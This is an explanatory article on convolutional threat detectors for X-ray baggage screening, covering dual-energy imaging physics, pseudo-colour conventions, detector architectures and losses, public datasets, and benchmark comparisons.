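# Adversarial robustness of convolutional threat detectors in X-ray baggage screening

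## What the scanner shows and what the detector must find

Baggage scanners send X-rays through a closed bag and form an image from the rays that come out the other side. A human screener uses the image to decide whether the bag holds a prohibited item, such as a firearm or a knife, that passengers may not carry through the checkpoint. For about a decade, researchers have trained convolutional neural networks to help with this decision. A convolutional network is a program that learns from many labelled images which patterns of pixels go with which kind of object. The networks used here are detectors, which draw a box around each suspected prohibited item and give the box a class and a confidence score. The *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), which the research centre CASRA wrote for a project of the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation, covers ten companies that offer such systems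 for airport checkpoints.

A detector is robust if it still finds prohibited items, without flagging too many harmless ones, despite changes such as a different scanner, a more cluttered bag, or a deliberate attempt to get something past the checkpoint. To understand why these changes matter, we need to know how the scanner forms its image, which is very different from a photograph.

### Why one reading is not enough

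A camera records light that bounces off surfaces. A scanner records the part of a beam that survives a trip through everything in its way, so an object in the middle of a bag leaves its mark on the picture even with other things in front of it. For a beam of a single energy and an object of one material the rule is

I = I₀ exp(−μt)

Here I₀ is the intensity that leaves the X-ray tube, I is the intensity that reaches the sensor behind the bag, t is the thickness of the object, and μ is the attenuation coefficient, which measures how strongly each centimetre of the material weakens the beam. *On the Impact of Using X-ray Energy Response Imagery for Object Detection* (Bhowmik, Gaus and Breckon, 2021) writes μ as the product of the material's density ρ and a factor α that depends on its atomic number Z and the beam's energy E: μ = α(Z,E)ρ.

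Taking logarithms gives −ln(I/I₀) = μt, so the sensor measures the product of μ and t but cannot separate them. Five centimetres of a material with μ = 0.2 cm⁻¹ and half a centimetre of a material with μ = 2 cm⁻¹ both give a product of 1 and let through 37% of the beam. A thick block of soap and a thin metal plate can therefore have the same shade on a grey single-energy image. *A Curve-based Material Recognition Method in MeV Dual-energy X-ray Imaging System* (2014) states more generally that an image at one energy contains only the cumulative density along one direction.

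A second reading at another energy helps because μ falls with energy at a rate that depends on the element. Two processes cause most of the attenuation at the energies baggage scanners use. In photoelectric absorption, an atom absorbs the whole photon, and the effect rises steeply with atomic number and falls steeply with energy. In Compton scattering, an electron deflects the photon, and the effect depends far more on the material's density than on its chemistry. *CRaFT-XDet* (2026), which proposes a detector for dual-energy images, gives the photoelectric part as Z⁴/E³, while *XSeg* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives it as Z³/E³. Both are approximations, and the exponent varies with the energy range and with whether the effect is measured per atom or per gram. Either way, a reading at about 80 kVp (peak tube voltage in kilovolts) responds strongly to atomic number, and one at about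 140 kVp responds mostly to density.

Dividing the photoelectric part μₚ by the Compton part μ꜀ cancels out thickness and density, giving an estimate of the effective atomic number, which Bhowmik and colleagues write as Z_eff = K′(μₚ/μ꜀)^(1/n), where K′ and n are constants. The number is called "effective" because a ray seldom passes through a single pure element, so the value is a kind of average over everything in the ray's path.

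*Method for Filling and Sharpening False Colour Layers* (Dmitruk, Mazur et al., 2016) describes a shortcut used by the colouring software of a commercial scanner. The scanner fires one beam at two sensor layers separated by a sheet of copper, one for the low-energy reading and one for the high. For every pixel, the software divides the logarithm of the low-energy reading by the logarithm of the high-energy reading. Each logarithm equals −μt, so in theory the thickness of a uniform object cancels and the ratio depends only on the material.

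### Two objects and their overlap

The example uses an organic block 5 cm thick and a metal plate 0.5 cm thick. The coefficients in the table are fictitious, chosen only to keep the numbers round.

| In the path of the beam | μt, low energy | μt, high energy | Share of beam that arrives (low / high) | Ratio low : high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic block, 5 cm | 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 | 0.20 × 5 = 1.0 | 30% / 37% | 1.2 |
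| Metal plate, 0.5 cm | 5.0 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 8% / 37% | 2.5 |
| Plate lying on block | 1.2 + 2.5 = 3.7 | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 | 2.5% / 14% | 1.85 |
| Uniform inorganic block, 4 cm | 0.925 × 4 = 3.7 | 0.50 × 4 = 2.0 | 2.5% / 14% | 1.85 |

The block and the plate are indistinguishable at the high energy because each transmits 37% of the beam. They differ clearly at the low energy, and their ratios are 1.2 and 2.5.

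When the plate lies on the block, their attenuations add along the ray and the ratio becomes 1.85, which matches neither object. It is the average of the two ratios, weighted by each object's attenuation at the high energy (equal in this case). The last row shows that a single block of some inorganic material gives exactly the same pair of readings, so no processing of those two numbers can tell the cases apart. The scanner takes two measurements per pixel, but there are at least four unknowns, the two materials and their thicknesses. Dmitruk and colleagues also cite too many variables as the reason for settling on an approximate material label.

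In a photograph, the front object would hide the rear one and keep its own colour. *BGM* (2024), a paper on mixing backgrounds in training images, stresses this difference and adds that an object made of both metal and organic material looks incoherent on an X-ray image. A kitchen knife with a steel blade and a plastic handle can look like two separate things. *Computer Vision on X-ray Data in Industrial Production and Security Applications* (Rafiei, Raitoharju and Iosifidis, 2022) distinguishes scanners that take one flat image from those that take several views and those that build a 3D volume. More views help somewhat. CASRA reports that detectors on dual-view machines miss fewer items because of overlap, since an item seen from a bad angle in one view is often seen from a better angle in the other.

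In real readings, unlike in the table, thickness does not cancel completely, because the tube emits a spread of energies and a thick object filters out the lower-energy photons first. Dmitruk and colleagues found that thickness had a major influence on which material label a pixel received. Their example is a fire extinguisher, a cylinder whose thickness along the beam changes from the middle to the edge. The bands are also much narrower than in the example above. On their machine, plastic covers ratios from 1.005 to 1.02 and metal covers 1.02 to 1.15, so a small error can move a pixel from one material to the next.

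### From readings to colours

To make the bag easier to interpret, the scanner merges its readings into one pseudo-colour image, in which colour indicates the type of material. *Towards Automatic Threat Detection* (Akcay and Breckon, 2020) describes this step as a look-up table that takes the intensity and the effective atomic number and returns a colour. Roughly, the atomic number determines the hue, and attenuation determines how dark the colour is.

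*The challenges of X-ray image analysis and the value of training* (Bracceschi, 2021) explains the usual convention to customs officers: orange for organic material, blue for metal, green for inorganic or mixed material, and dark blue to black where the beam did not get through. If a table assigns orange to ratios below 1.5, green to ratios from 1.5 to 2.1, and blue to anything higher, the organic block in the worked example comes out orange, the plate blue and their overlap green. This agrees with Bracceschi's warning that overlapping materials may appear green. If the upper boundary were 1.8 instead of 2.1, the same overlap would be blue.

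Manufacturers choose where those boundaries go and which hue stands for which band, and their choices differ. Rapiscan Systems uses orange for organic, green for mixed and blue for metallic material. *The 8-Color Industry Advantage*, a brochure from its competitor Astrophysics, compares a three-colour table with an eight-colour one, in which glass changes from green to yellow, sugar and water from orange to rust, and bone from blue to cyan. Dmitruk and colleagues colour metal blue and plastic orange but the organic band green, a scheme they describe as common. A packet of sugar would presumably be orange under Rapiscan's scheme and green under theirs. That difference is hard to reconcile with Bracceschi's claim that colours vary only slightly between manufacturers, though the claim may be fair for most machines and for a trained human eye.

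The differences carry over into the datasets researchers use to train detectors. Gao and colleagues compared three public datasets and found that two were greenish and the third was clearly different in colour. The maker's table is only part of the cause. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025) describes EDS, a dataset of 14,219 images from three scanners, in which colour, depth and texture vary with the machine's specifications and wear. Even one machine can show the same bag in several ways. The scanner used for *STING-BEE* (2025), a paper on a vision-language model, offers edge enhancement and separate display modes for high and low penetration.

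Display modes can affect detectors as well as screeners, because many detectors do not work from the raw readings. According to CASRA, a detector for flat X-ray images that runs on its own computer is typically connected between the scanner and the monitor. It then receives the finished colour picture, presumably with whatever display settings are in use.

Two papers try to recover the two energy readings from the coloured image. *CRaFT-XDet* uses the red and green channels as a stand-in for the low-energy reading and the blue channel for the high-energy one. Gao and colleagues instead take the largest of the three channels at each pixel as the high-energy reading and the smallest as the low-energy one. The two rules give opposite answers on an orange pixel, where red is the largest channel and blue the smallest. *CRaFT-XDet* calls its rule a heuristic that may need recalibration for non-standard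 colour tables. That caution seems right for both rules, because we can't tell which is closer to the true readings without the manufacturer's colour table.

### Scoring a detector

Commercial detectors usually mark a suspected item with a coloured box on the screener's monitor. CASRA found that most products can also display the item's class, but that only a few display the confidence score by default. Researchers need to define when such a box counts as correct.

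The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box shares with the true one, divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so IoU is 0.67. A screener would find that box useful. It counts as a hit at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at the threshold of 0.7 that Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues (2019) used for their hit and false-alarm counts in *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*. Bhowmik and colleagues average over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and this box would pass four of them. A score of 0.7 in one paper and 0.9 in another may therefore describe equally good detectors.

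Average precision (AP) also accounts for confidence scores. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of true items that it finds. Both are calculated at each point in a list of all the boxes for one class, sorted from most to least confident. Recall never falls along the list, while precision can rise or fall. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, a number between 0 and 1. If the test images contain three knives and the detector draws four boxes that are, from most to least confident, right, right, wrong and right, then precision is 1 at the first knife, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third, and AP is about 0.92. AP would be lower if the wrong box came first. The mean AP over all classes is called mAP, and it can be high even when AP for one class is low.

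AP suits comparisons between networks. Someone who runs a checkpoint will care more about how many bags with a prohibited item the detector flags and how many harmless bags it stops. These are the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and they count images, not boxes. Here is an invented test with 1,000 images:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a prohibited item | 90 | 10 | 100 |
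| Images without one | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The detection rate is 90/100, or 90%, and the false-alarm rate is 45/900, or 5%. Of the 135 flags, 90 are right, a precision of 67%, but this depends on one image in ten containing a prohibited item. By Akcay and Breckon's count, 8,929 of the 1,059,231 images in SIXray, a public collection from subway stations, have labelled prohibited items. With the same two rates, a detector would correctly flag about 8,000 images there and wrongly flag about 52,500, so only 13% of its flags would be right. The rarity of prohibited items therefore greatly affects precision, and so AP, without changing the detection rate or the false-alarm rate.

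Manufacturers that answered CASRA's question reported detection rates above 80%, often above 90%, and false-alarm rates from almost zero to 10%. CASRA treats these as rough estimates because the figures do not come from a common set of items. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) still describes such claims as difficult to verify independently. CASRA defines a false alarm as a mark on a harmless item, so three wrong boxes in one bag could count as three false alarms, whereas the table above would count one. Gaus and colleagues count false alarms per image in their test with harmless objects.

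### "Adversarial" and "transfer"

In most of machine learning, an adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model fail. In baggage screening, that would be an evasion attack, which aims to make a detector miss or mislabel a prohibited item. Gaus and colleagues instead use "adversarial" for a dataset with 200 images of bags containing harmless L-shaped metal objects that resemble a firearm in outline, and 200 images with real prohibited items. They test whether the detector raises false alarms on the harmless objects. Ordinary luggage also contains look-alikes, such as the metal bag supports that CASRA says detectors mistake for knives.

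Look-alike objects and evasion attacks cause errors in different rows of the count table. Look-alikes increase the number of harmless images that a detector flags, which raises the false-alarm rate. Successful evasion attacks increase the number of prohibited items that it misses, which lowers the detection rate. Good results against look-alikes are weak evidence of robustness to attacks, and vice versa. The two goals can also conflict, because raising the confidence score required for an alarm reduces false alarms from look-alikes but lets more prohibited items through. "Adversarial training" can also mean a method unrelated to attacks, in which one network generates images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. Akcay and Breckon review several uses of that method in X-ray work.

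"Transfer" is even more confusing, because a single paper will often use it in two ways. Bhowmik and colleagues take networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, and tune them on X-ray images. They call this transfer learning, though pre-training is the plainer name. In the same paper, they use "cross-scanner transferability" to mean how well a detector trained on images from a Gilardoni scanner works on images from Smiths and Rapiscan machines, which is scanner transfer. In research on attacks, "transferability" usually means model-to-model transfer, or how far an input that misleads one detector also misleads another.

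The experiments have little in common. To test pre-training, researchers change the network's starting weights and keep the test images the same. To test scanner transfer, they keep the trained detector and change the source of the images. To test model-to-model transfer, they keep the input and change the detector. A high value is good for scanner transfer, because a checkpoint can then replace its machines without training a new detector from scratch, but bad for model-to-model transfer, because a weakness in one product is then probably a weakness in others. Gaus and colleagues moved detectors from one scanner to another and tested them on bags with metal brackets inside, although readers of the attack literature could easily take "transferability" and "adversarial" in the paper's title to mean a study of attacks that carry over between models.

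## How detectors are trained, and how they score on familiar data

A detector learns from images in which people have drawn a box around each prohibited item and named its class. During training, the network predicts the boxes and classes, a formula called the loss measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and the training program adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss. Most baggage detectors began as detectors for photographs. Faster R-CNN is an early one that X-ray researchers still build on, and later designs are easiest to understand as changes to it.

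### One image through Faster R-CNN

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) splits object detection into two stages. The first finds regions that might contain an object of any kind, and the second identifies what each region contains.

A stack of convolutional layers (13 in the version built on the VGG-16 network) turns an image 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high into a grid of about 60 by 40 cells, one for every 16 × 16 pixels. Each cell holds a list of numbers, called features, that describe the patterns around that spot.

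At every cell, a small network called the region proposal network evaluates nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. The whole image has roughly 20,000 anchors. For each one, the network outputs a score for whether it contains an object and four numbers that adjust its position and size. Many of the adjusted boxes cover the same object, so a step called non-maximum suppression removes any box whose IoU with a higher-scoring box exceeds 0.7. About 2,000 boxes remain, and the detector keeps at most the 300 with the highest scores.

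The second stage resamples the features inside each remaining box to a fixed size, gives a probability for each class and for "background", and corrects the box once more. Because both stages use the same features, generating the proposals took only 10 of the 198 milliseconds needed per image on the hardware tested.

The four correction numbers compare a box with its anchor:

t_x = (x − x_a)/w_a, t_y = (y − y_a)/h_a, t_w = ln(w/w_a), t_h = ln(h/h_a)

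Here x and y are the centre of the box, w and h are its width and height, and the subscript a marks the anchor. Suppose an anchor is 128 pixels square, and the firearm it partly covers has a true box 144 pixels wide and 112 high, centred 8 pixels to the right of the anchor's centre. The correct values are then t_x = 8/128 = 0.06, t_y = 0, t_w = ln(144/128) = 0.12 and t_h = ln(112/128) = −0.13. Because of the division by the anchor's size, the same numbers describe the same relative error for a small pocket knife and a large laptop.

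Ren and colleagues switched off parts of the first stage to see what each contributed, using a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes. Without the box adjustment, mAP fell from 0.568 to 0.521. When they passed 100 random boxes to the next stage instead of the 100 highest-scoring ones, mAP fell from 0.551 to 0.446.

### The detection loss

For the first stage, the loss over one image is

L = (1/N_cls) Σ L_cls(pᵢ, pᵢ*) + λ (1/N_reg) Σ pᵢ* L_reg(tᵢ, tᵢ*)

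The first sum penalizes wrong scores. For anchor i, pᵢ is the predicted probability that it holds an object, and pᵢ* is the label, 1 for an object and 0 for background. L_cls is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right answer, so a confident mistake adds a large loss. The second sum penalizes wrong boxes by comparing the predicted corrections tᵢ with the right ones tᵢ*. The factor pᵢ* removes background anchors, which have no right box. L_reg grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, which stops a few very bad boxes from dominating. N_cls and N_reg are scaling constants, and λ sets the balance between the two sums. λ needs no fine adjustment, since mAP stayed within about a point for values from 1 to 100.

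An anchor is labelled 1 if its IoU with a true box is above 0.7, or if no other anchor has a higher IoU with that box. It is labelled 0 if its IoU with every true box is below 0.3. Anchors that meet neither condition are not used in training. The 128-pixel anchor above has an IoU of 0.79 with the firearm, so it is labelled 1. The second-stage loss has the same form, but uses a probability for each class instead of a single probability for "object".

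Nearly all anchors in a bag image are background, so if all of them counted toward the training loss, the network could achieve a low loss by classifying everything as background. Ren and colleagues therefore sample 256 anchors at random from each image, of which up to half can be objects.

### Masks, and detection in one stage

*Mask R-CNN* (2017) keeps both stages and, besides the class and the box, predicts a mask that marks which pixels in the box belong to the object. It predicts one mask per class and uses the class output to choose among them. It also predicts the masks for different boxes separately, so two masks can cover the same pixels. This suits X-ray images, where one pixel can belong to both a knife and the laptop above it.

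As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, RoIPool, the earlier method for taking features from a box, rounds the box's edges to the nearest grid cell. With 16-pixel cells, an edge at pixel 200 falls at cell 12.5, so rounding moves it by 8 pixels, which could be most of the width of a thin blade. This error is more harmful when a detector predicts masks. Mask R-CNN replaces RoIPool with RoIAlign, which leaves the edge where it is and interpolates between the neighbouring cells.

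RetinaNet, introduced by Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, classifies every anchor and corrects its box in a single pass, without a proposal stage. It uses several grids, fine ones for small objects and coarse ones for large objects, with anchors from 32 to 813 pixels across. One-stage detectors like this are simpler and can be faster, but they must classify around 100,000 candidate boxes per image, because no earlier stage has narrowed them to a few hundred or thousand. Background boxes may outnumber objects by 1,000 to 1.

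The detector gets most of these background boxes right without trouble. Each still adds a little to the ordinary loss, −ln(p_t), where p_t is the probability given to the right answer, and 100,000 small amounts add up. The focal loss multiplies each by a factor that shrinks as the answer improves:

FL(p_t) = −(1 − p_t)^γ ln(p_t)

Lin and colleagues found that γ = 2 worked best. At that setting, a background box with p_t = 0.9 keeps only 1% of its loss, since (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, while a box with p_t = 0.1 keeps 81%. The next table applies this to an invented image with 99,900 easy background boxes at p_t = 0.9 and 100 hard boxes on prohibited items at p_t = 0.1.

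| | Total from easy background | Total from hard items | Items' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 10,526 | 230 | 2% |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 105 | 187 | 64% |

Training with the focal loss mostly corrects missed items, whereas the ordinary loss would mostly make the detector slightly more certain about boxes it already gets right. Lin and colleagues also multiply the loss by a weight α that differs between objects and background, which helped slightly. RetinaNet reached an AP of 0.391 on COCO, a large set of photographs, beating every single model with one or two stages published at the time.

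The focal loss has a drawback when labels are wrong. Lin and colleagues point out that robust losses give less weight to examples with large errors, while the focal loss does the opposite. If annotators miss a knife and the detector finds it with 90% confidence, the focal loss treats the detection as a large error on background and gives it nearly full weight. The labels of SIXray, described below, contained omissions of this kind.

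### Pre-training on photographs

Labeled X-ray images are scarce, so researchers seldom start from random weights. Instead, they take a network pre-trained on photographs, replace its output layers with new ones for their own classes, and continue training on X-ray images, a step known as fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues used the same method to move from one photograph task to another. They took their shared layers from a network trained on ImageNet, started only the new layers from random values, and kept the earliest layers fixed in the VGG-16 version.

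Features learned from photographs can help a network detect threats in X-rays, even though X-rays have no lighting, little surface texture, and objects that show through one another. Akcay and Breckon describe an early test on telling images with a gun from images without one. The researchers froze more and more layers of AlexNet, a network trained on photographs, so that those layers could not adapt to X-rays. Even with all of them frozen, the network did much better than a classifier that used hand-designed features.

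A recent experiment gives more detail about which layers need to change. In *DERA*, Michael, Alansari and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Grounding DINO, a detector pre-trained on photographs paired with text, after adding a branch that responds to edges. AP on the PIDray dataset was 0.745 when the whole image network could adapt, 0.742 with the early layers frozen, and 0.736 with all but the last of its four blocks frozen. The early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and corners, which look similar in photographs and X-rays. The later layers combine these patterns into objects and had more to learn. Michael and colleagues did not train the same network from random weights, so the experiment doesn't measure the total benefit of pre-training.

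More pre-training does not always help. In the same paper, two other detectors pre-trained on photographs and text, RegionCLIP and YOLO-World, scored 0.285 and 0.376 on PIDray, while the much older Faster R-CNN scored 0.597. On CLCXray, a dataset of blades and liquid containers, YOLO-World matched Faster R-CNN. Michael and colleagues suggest that matching image regions to words is not enough to overcome the weak texture and overlapping objects in X-ray images.

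Edge information can also reduce accuracy. When Michael and colleagues replaced their learned edge branch with a standard edge filter, AP at an IoU threshold of 0.75 was 0.753, lower than the 0.776 of the detector with no edge branch. Many of the strong outlines in a bag belong to harmless objects, and a fixed filter responds to all of them.

Pre-training also requires input with three colour channels, which pseudo-colour images have but raw scanner readings lack. Akcay and Breckon report that the best network in one study of cargo scans started from random weights and took two channels, the raw reading and its logarithm. Pre-training may therefore be unnecessary when there are enough images.

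### Four public datasets

Most published scores come from a few public datasets. The figures in the table and the comparison of ten detectors below come from *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*.

| Dataset | Source | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIXray (2019) | Subway stations | 1,059,231, of which 8,929 show a prohibited item | 6: gun, knife, wrench, pliers, scissors, hammer |
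| OPIXray (2020) | Airport, with bags arranged by security inspectors | 8,885 | 5: folding, straight, utility and multi-tool knives, scissors |
| HiXray (2021) | Airport | 45,364, showing 102,928 items | 8: two types of portable charger, water, laptop, mobile phone, tablet, cosmetics, non-metallic lighter |
| PIDray (2021) | Checkpoints at airports, subway and railway stations | 47,677 | 12: gun, knife, wrench, pliers, scissors, hammer, handcuffs, baton, sprayer, power bank, lighter, bullet |

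Despite their similar names, the datasets differ in content and structure. HiXray has no firearms or knives, so a good score on it is no evidence that a detector can find weapons. OPIXray contains almost only blades, and its test images are grouped into three levels by how much other objects cover the prohibited item. PIDray's test images are also in three groups: bags with one prohibited item, bags with several, and bags with a deliberately hidden one. PIDray provides masks as well as boxes, so it suits Mask R-CNN and similar designs.

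SIXray is the only one of the four with a realistic share of harmless bags, but its labels were incomplete. In 2022, researchers searched the images labeled harmless and found another 2,578 with prohibited items. They added these to a smaller version called SIXray-D, which has 11,401 images with bounding boxes. Many later papers, including the 2025 comparison, use SIXray-D but call it SIXray.

### Rare items and synthetic images

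The focal loss addresses the imbalance between background boxes and objects within a single image. The datasets are also imbalanced as a whole. Only one SIXray image in 119 shows a prohibited item, and some classes are much rarer than others. By Akcay and Breckon's count, OPIXray has 1,044 straight knives but 2,042 multi-tool knives, and the straight knife is among the classes on which the detectors in the 2025 comparison scored lowest. The comparison attributes low scores mainly to low density and complicated shape, but a straight knife is dense and simply shaped, so the shortage of examples may matter more for this class.

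Researchers can give rare classes more weight in the loss, show the detector their images more often, or make new images. The oldest way to make them is threat image projection, which airports also use to train screeners. It multiplies a cut-out image of a prohibited item into the image of a harmless bag. Multiplication follows from the attenuation rule: if a spot in the bag lets through 40% of the beam and a knife lets through 20%, together they let through 8%. The method needs a clean cut-out of every item, and it cannot show an item in a pose nobody has scanned. Generative networks can produce new poses and shapes, but they also need cut-outs to learn from.

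Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Generative Synthetic Data for X-ray Prohibited Item Detection*, avoid the cut-outs. They use a diffusion model, a program that produces an image by removing noise step by step, and guide it with a text label and a box. The model repaints part of a real bag image to add an item such as a knife, without changing the rest. The new item rarely fills the requested box exactly, so a second program finds the item's outline and redraws the box. The generated items also look too clear, so a last step blends in part of another object from the bag.

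Adding these images to the real ones raised the DINO detector's mAP on PIDray from 0.684 to 0.707. Threat image projection gave 0.690, and the better of two older generative methods gave 0.695. When Sun and colleagues used two other diffusion models to generate the whole image instead, mAP fell to about 0.65, below the score without synthetic images, because the invented bags did not look like real ones. Redrawing the boxes alone raised mAP to 0.703, from 0.696 without either of the last two steps.

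The gains elsewhere were smaller. Scores rose from 0.493 to 0.504 on HiXray, from 0.395 to 0.401 on OPIXray, and by only 0.003 for one convolutional detector on PIDray. Sun and colleagues give a single score for each setting, so a difference of 0.003 could be due to chance. They also trained every detector for six passes through its training set, so adding synthetic images meant more training steps. Part of the improvement over real images alone may come from that extra training. The comparison with the other synthetic methods is probably fairer.

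Scores vary widely between classes. With real images only, AP on PIDray was 0.906 for wrenches but 0.387 for knives and 0.296 for guns, the two lowest scores of the twelve classes. Synthetic images raised knives to 0.445 and guns to 0.368. A detector with an mAP of about 0.7 was therefore weakest on the items that matter most at a checkpoint. Guns are also the hardest PIDray class in the 2025 comparison, but they are among the easiest in SIXray, so their shape can't fully explain the low scores.

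### Early scores and the 2025 comparison

In 2018, Akçay and colleagues at Durham University reported an mAP of 0.885 on six classes: firearms, firearm parts, knives, ceramic knives, cameras and laptops. Akcay and Breckon's survey lists 0.974 for firearms alone. The best result it lists for detection with hand-designed features is 0.461, though on different data. The 2018 results were encouraging for a new method, but the 15,449 images used came from one model of scanner and are not public, so other researchers cannot test newer detectors on them.

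The survey's entry for SIXray is much lower, at 0.439. The detectors in the 2025 comparison scored between 0.83 and 0.91 on SIXray at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but much of that difference may not come from better networks. The newer test uses the small version of the dataset, which has corrected labels and leaves out about a million harmless images that could have produced false alarms.

*Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* trains and tests ten detectors on the same images, which makes it more useful than a list of scores from separate papers. The five convolutional detectors use YOLOv8, a fast one-stage detector that doesn't use anchors, and three of them add a module designed for X-ray images. Two others are transformers, which use attention to relate distant parts of an image directly, whereas a convolutional layer combines only neighbouring points.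 The remaining three combine the two approaches. The comparison doesn't include Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN or RetinaNet.

The scores in the table are averages over OPIXray, CLCXray, SIXray, HiXray and PIDray. They exclude the sixth dataset, EDS, whose training and test images come from different scanners. The times are for one image on a consumer graphics card.

| Detector | Type | mAP at IoU 0.5 | mAP averaged over IoU 0.50–0.95 | Time (ms) |
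|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | Convolutional | 0.849 | 0.643 | 7.5 |
| YOLOv8 with Next-ViT-S | Hybrid | 0.858 | 0.643 | 12.2 |
| YOLOv8 with HGNetV2 | Convolutional | 0.851 | 0.633 | 5.3 |
| Co-DETR with Swin-B | Transformer | 0.860 | 0.615 | 187 |
| RT-DETR with HGNetV2 | Hybrid | 0.839 | 0.603 | 9.3 |
| RT-DETR with Next-ViT-S | Hybrid | 0.839 | 0.603 | 16.5 |
| DINO with Swin-B | Transformer | 0.844 | 0.595 | 160 |
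| YOLOv8 + DOAM | Convolutional, X-ray module | 0.797 | 0.573 | 27.1 |
| YOLOv8 + CHR | Convolutional, X-ray module | 0.798 | 0.567 | 5.6 |
| YOLOv8 + LIM | Convolutional, X-ray module | 0.793 | 0.560 | 15.9 |

The hybrid of YOLOv8 and Next-ViT-S has the best average score in the paper, but its lead depends on EDS. On the other five datasets, it ties with plain YOLOv8. The ranking also depends on how closely a predicted box must match the true one. Co-DETR is slightly ahead at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but falls behind when stricter thresholds are included, so it finds about as many items with less exact boxes. The looser measure may be more relevant to a screener.

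Co-DETR takes 187 milliseconds per image, 25 times as long as YOLOv8. That is about five images a second, which could be fast enough for a lane that screens a bag every few seconds if the checkpoint has similar hardware.

The three X-ray modules made YOLOv8 worse on every dataset, although they had helped the older detectors on which their designers tested them. The paper's proposed explanation is "architectural disharmony", meaning that the modules do not fit the newer network, but none of its experiments check this.

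I would not read much into the gaps among the top four, and the next few points explain why.

The detectors differ in pretraining and training length as well as architecture. The convolutional detectors and the hybrid of RT-DETR and HGNetV2 were pretrained on COCO, and the others on versions of ImageNet. YOLOv8 trained for up to 100 passes through the data, and the transformers for 36. Such choices can affect scores a great deal. DINO with a Swin network scores 0.655 on PIDray in this comparison, but Sun and colleagues got 0.761 from the same combination with real images only. That difference of 0.106 compares with a range of 0.152 on PIDray between the best and worst of the seven detectors without X-ray modules.

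The paper also seems to have used two different methods to calculate the overall PIDray scores. The overall score equals the plain mean of the three test groups for five of the ten detectors, including both transformers, but is higher than that mean for the other five, including the two leaders. Using the plain mean for all ten lowers YOLOv8 and the leading hybrid to 0.637 each and leaves Co-DETR at 0.615, so the order at the top does not change.

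The paper counts every item in the PIDray test set as small, under 32 × 32 pixels, and argues that convolutional detectors do well there partly because of this. That explanation is also doubtful, because Michael and colleagues report separate scores for medium and large items in the same dataset, and Sun and colleagues put the average area of a PIDray gun or knife above 10,000 pixels, about ten times that limit.

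### The limits of a same-source test

In a same-source test, researchers divide one collection into a training part and a test part. SIXray-D, for example, has a random 90/10 split. Both parts share the same scanners, colour tables and kinds of luggage. Where staff arranged the bags, the same knives may also appear in both. A detector can score well by relying on any of these regularities, so its score doesn't show how well it would work on images from a new scanner.

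Detectors can score poorly even on data from the same source as their training images. Michael and colleagues trained and tested ten detectors on the standard split of STCray, a collection of 46,642 images in 21 classes. Faster R-CNN scored highest, with an AP of only 0.127, ahead of newer models that had clearly beaten it on PIDray. A ranking from one dataset can therefore fail to hold on another, even when each detector is trained on the dataset used to test it.

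Scores on harder images from the same source give some idea of robustness. For YOLOv8, mAP at an IoU of 0.5 falls from 0.911 on PIDray bags with one item to 0.797 on bags with a deliberately hidden one. On OPIXray it falls only from 0.877 to 0.852 between the least and most covered items. But the people who hid the PIDray items did so before these detectors existed, so they could not look for a particular detector's weaknesses, as a real attacker might.

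The tests also contain too few harmless bags to measure false alarms. Every image in OPIXray shows at least one prohibited item, so a detector could in principle flag every harmless bag at a checkpoint and still get the same OPIXray score.

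## Experiments that change the input: colour, raw energy readings, compression and clutter

Researchers can learn more about which image features a detector uses by changing the image in a known way and scoring the detector again. A benchmark score alone doesn't show whether the detector recognises a laptop by its outline, by the colours one scanner gives to batteries and circuit boards, or by both. If the score hardly changes, the detector did not rely much on what the researchers removed.

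The scanner adds colour only after measuring the bag, but *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (2019) gives two reasons for training on coloured images. Colour carries information about materials, which helps because many weapons contain metal, and it makes the input more like the photographs used in pre-training.

### Colour against raw readings

Bhowmik and colleagues at Durham University tested how much colour matters. They used 7,022 images from a Gilardoni scanner that also provided the high-energy reading, low-energy reading and effective atomic number at each pixel. The images show six classes of everyday goods: bottles, hairdryers, irons, toasters, phones or tablets, and laptops. They trained four networks on 70% of the images and tested them on the rest. The networks were Mask R-CNN; Cascade Mask R-CNN, which refines its boxes over several stages;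 CARAFE, a two-stage detector that enlarges coarse feature grids more carefully; and YOLACT, a one-stage detector based on RetinaNet. The scores are mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

| Images | Mask R-CNN | YOLACT | CARAFE | Cascade Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-colour | 0.677 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.693 |
| High-energy reading | 0.652 | 0.657 | 0.661 | 0.677 |
| Low-energy reading | 0.653 | 0.651 | 0.662 | 0.674 |
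| Effective atomic number | 0.616 | 0.589 | 0.616 | 0.627 |
| All three raw images, one per channel | 0.660 | 0.645 | 0.673 | 0.678 |
| Pseudo-colour and raw images | 0.680 | 0.686 | 0.700 | 0.697 |

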